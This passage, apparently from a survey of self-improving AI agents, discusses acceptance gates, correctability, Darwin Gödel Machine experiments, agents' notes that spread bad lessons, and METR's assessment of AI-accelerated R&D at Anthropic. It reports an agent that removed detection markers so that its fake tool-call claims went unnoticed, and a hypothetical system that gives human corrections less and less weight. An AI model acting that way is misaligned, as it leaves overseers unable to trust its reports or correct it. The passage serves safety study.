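This protection requires either large improvements or many test examples. With K = 100, δ = 1% and 10,000 test examples, ε is about 0.10 if the missing constant is 1, so a change has to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, the figure is about 2 points. The gate can also accept only a limited number of changes, at most 20 if the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 1 point.

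The guarantee requires independent examples from a source that doesn't change, and an agent that alters its surroundings can break that condition. The guarantee also covers only the errors that the test counts.

A system that exceeds the capacity ceiling loses the guarantee, but it won't necessarily fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. They worry that a self-modifying system could keep adding capacity until its success on the available data no longer justified trusting it on other data.

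The gate must also stay out of the system's control. A system that gains from faster approval has a reason to weaken the gate, just as a robot has a reason to remove a penalty that lowers its score. Engineers can make the gate unchangeable, run it on separate hardware, or require any change to it to pass a second gate. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved how to protect the second gate.

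#### Whether a system stays correctable

A system could pass every test and still become harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that learns from both its task reward and human corrections. It gradually gives the corrections less weight because they interfere with the reward. Its performance stays high, but the same amount of correction changes its behaviour less and less.

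Wang and colleagues suggest testing directly whether a system can still unlearn a given behaviour from a fixed number of examples. One objection is that hard limits on a system's actions would be safer than relying on it to keep learning. They agree that such limits are often the best immediate protection, but argue that people will also need to correct the system when rules or circumstances change.

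The experiment provides little evidence that the problem occurs. It applied the same correction to a small model that had stopped training at a set point and to one that had continued. Accuracy improved by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second, a difference much smaller than the error margin of more than 0.3 points on each figure. The models also didn't choose their own modifications, so the experiment tested the effect of longer training rather than an incentive to resist correction.

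### Experiments on self-improving agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied records of its performance, chose an improvement and rewrote its own code, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

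The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The improvements also helped with a different language model, which suggests that the agents had not merely adapted to one model's quirks.

The Polyglot result shows why repeated selection needs a final test on fresh tasks. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, over 7 points higher than on the full set. Choosing the best of many versions favours those with lucky scores, although with only 50 tasks the gap could also be due to chance.

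The system kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code, including those whose scores had fallen. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a check that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them and prevented the best result. The archive also let the researchers trace each change and go back to an earlier version.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and found no harmful behaviour. However, the benchmarks measured only whether the agents solved their tasks, so we can't tell from the higher scores whether the agents had become more or less likely to cause unrequested damage.

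In another run, an agent clearly defeated its gate. The language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not. To detect this, the researchers had the software add special markers to its records whenever it ran a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers scored agents on how well they prevented such imitation.

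One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers it had been told not to change. The false claims continued, but the check no longer detected them. Another agent made real progress but scored only 1.67, so a gate that chose the highest score would have selected the agent that had disabled the check. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and say that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it, as Moser and colleagues' analysis of hidden gates would suggest.

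#### Lessons that spread

An agent can also change itself by keeping notes. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes down lessons after each task and consults them later. They used three sets of web-browsing tasks and repeated each experiment three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run when the agent kept notes than when it didn't.

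The order of the tasks also mattered. On the WebArena benchmark, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easier ones. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the success rate was 4.5 points lower than without notes.

Some of the damage came from bad lessons. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated a distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. This is usually wrong for a journey by road, but it was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent saved the method as a lesson and used it more and more often. The earlier the formula entered its notes, the more often it came up later.

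The researchers gave the note-writing system the benchmark's verdict on each task, so it usually had accurate information about whether the agent had succeeded. But a correct verdict doesn't show that the lesson drawn from the task is sound. One bad note also affected many later tasks, so the mistakes were not independent. More detailed feedback and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the lost performance.

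These experiments measured lost performance, not harm to other people, and agents with better ways of checking their notes might do better. They still show that a self-improvement loop can make a system worse without anyone intending it.

#### Systems that edit the improvement process

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that selected agents and maintained the archive. Later researchers have improved that procedure or made it editable. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than by the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such editing may speed up improvement, but it makes it more important to keep the gate separate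 from whatever the system can edit.

### How far AI now helps to build AI

The largest loop of this kind includes people, since AI companies use their current models to help develop the next ones and then decide which versions to keep. From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

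Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range of METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. On those figures, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

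Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The main index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other kinds of work.

People still directed the research. Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

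People can direct research without checking every change. Someone who tells an AI system what to build may never look for side effects.

Outside scrutiny of this larger loop is limited. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and found that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

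Faster development also leaves less time for the long tests that Moser and colleagues recommend. If development doubles in speed, developers make as much progress during a six-month trial for delayed side effects as they once made in a year. They are therefore more likely to have replaced the tested version by the time the results arrive.
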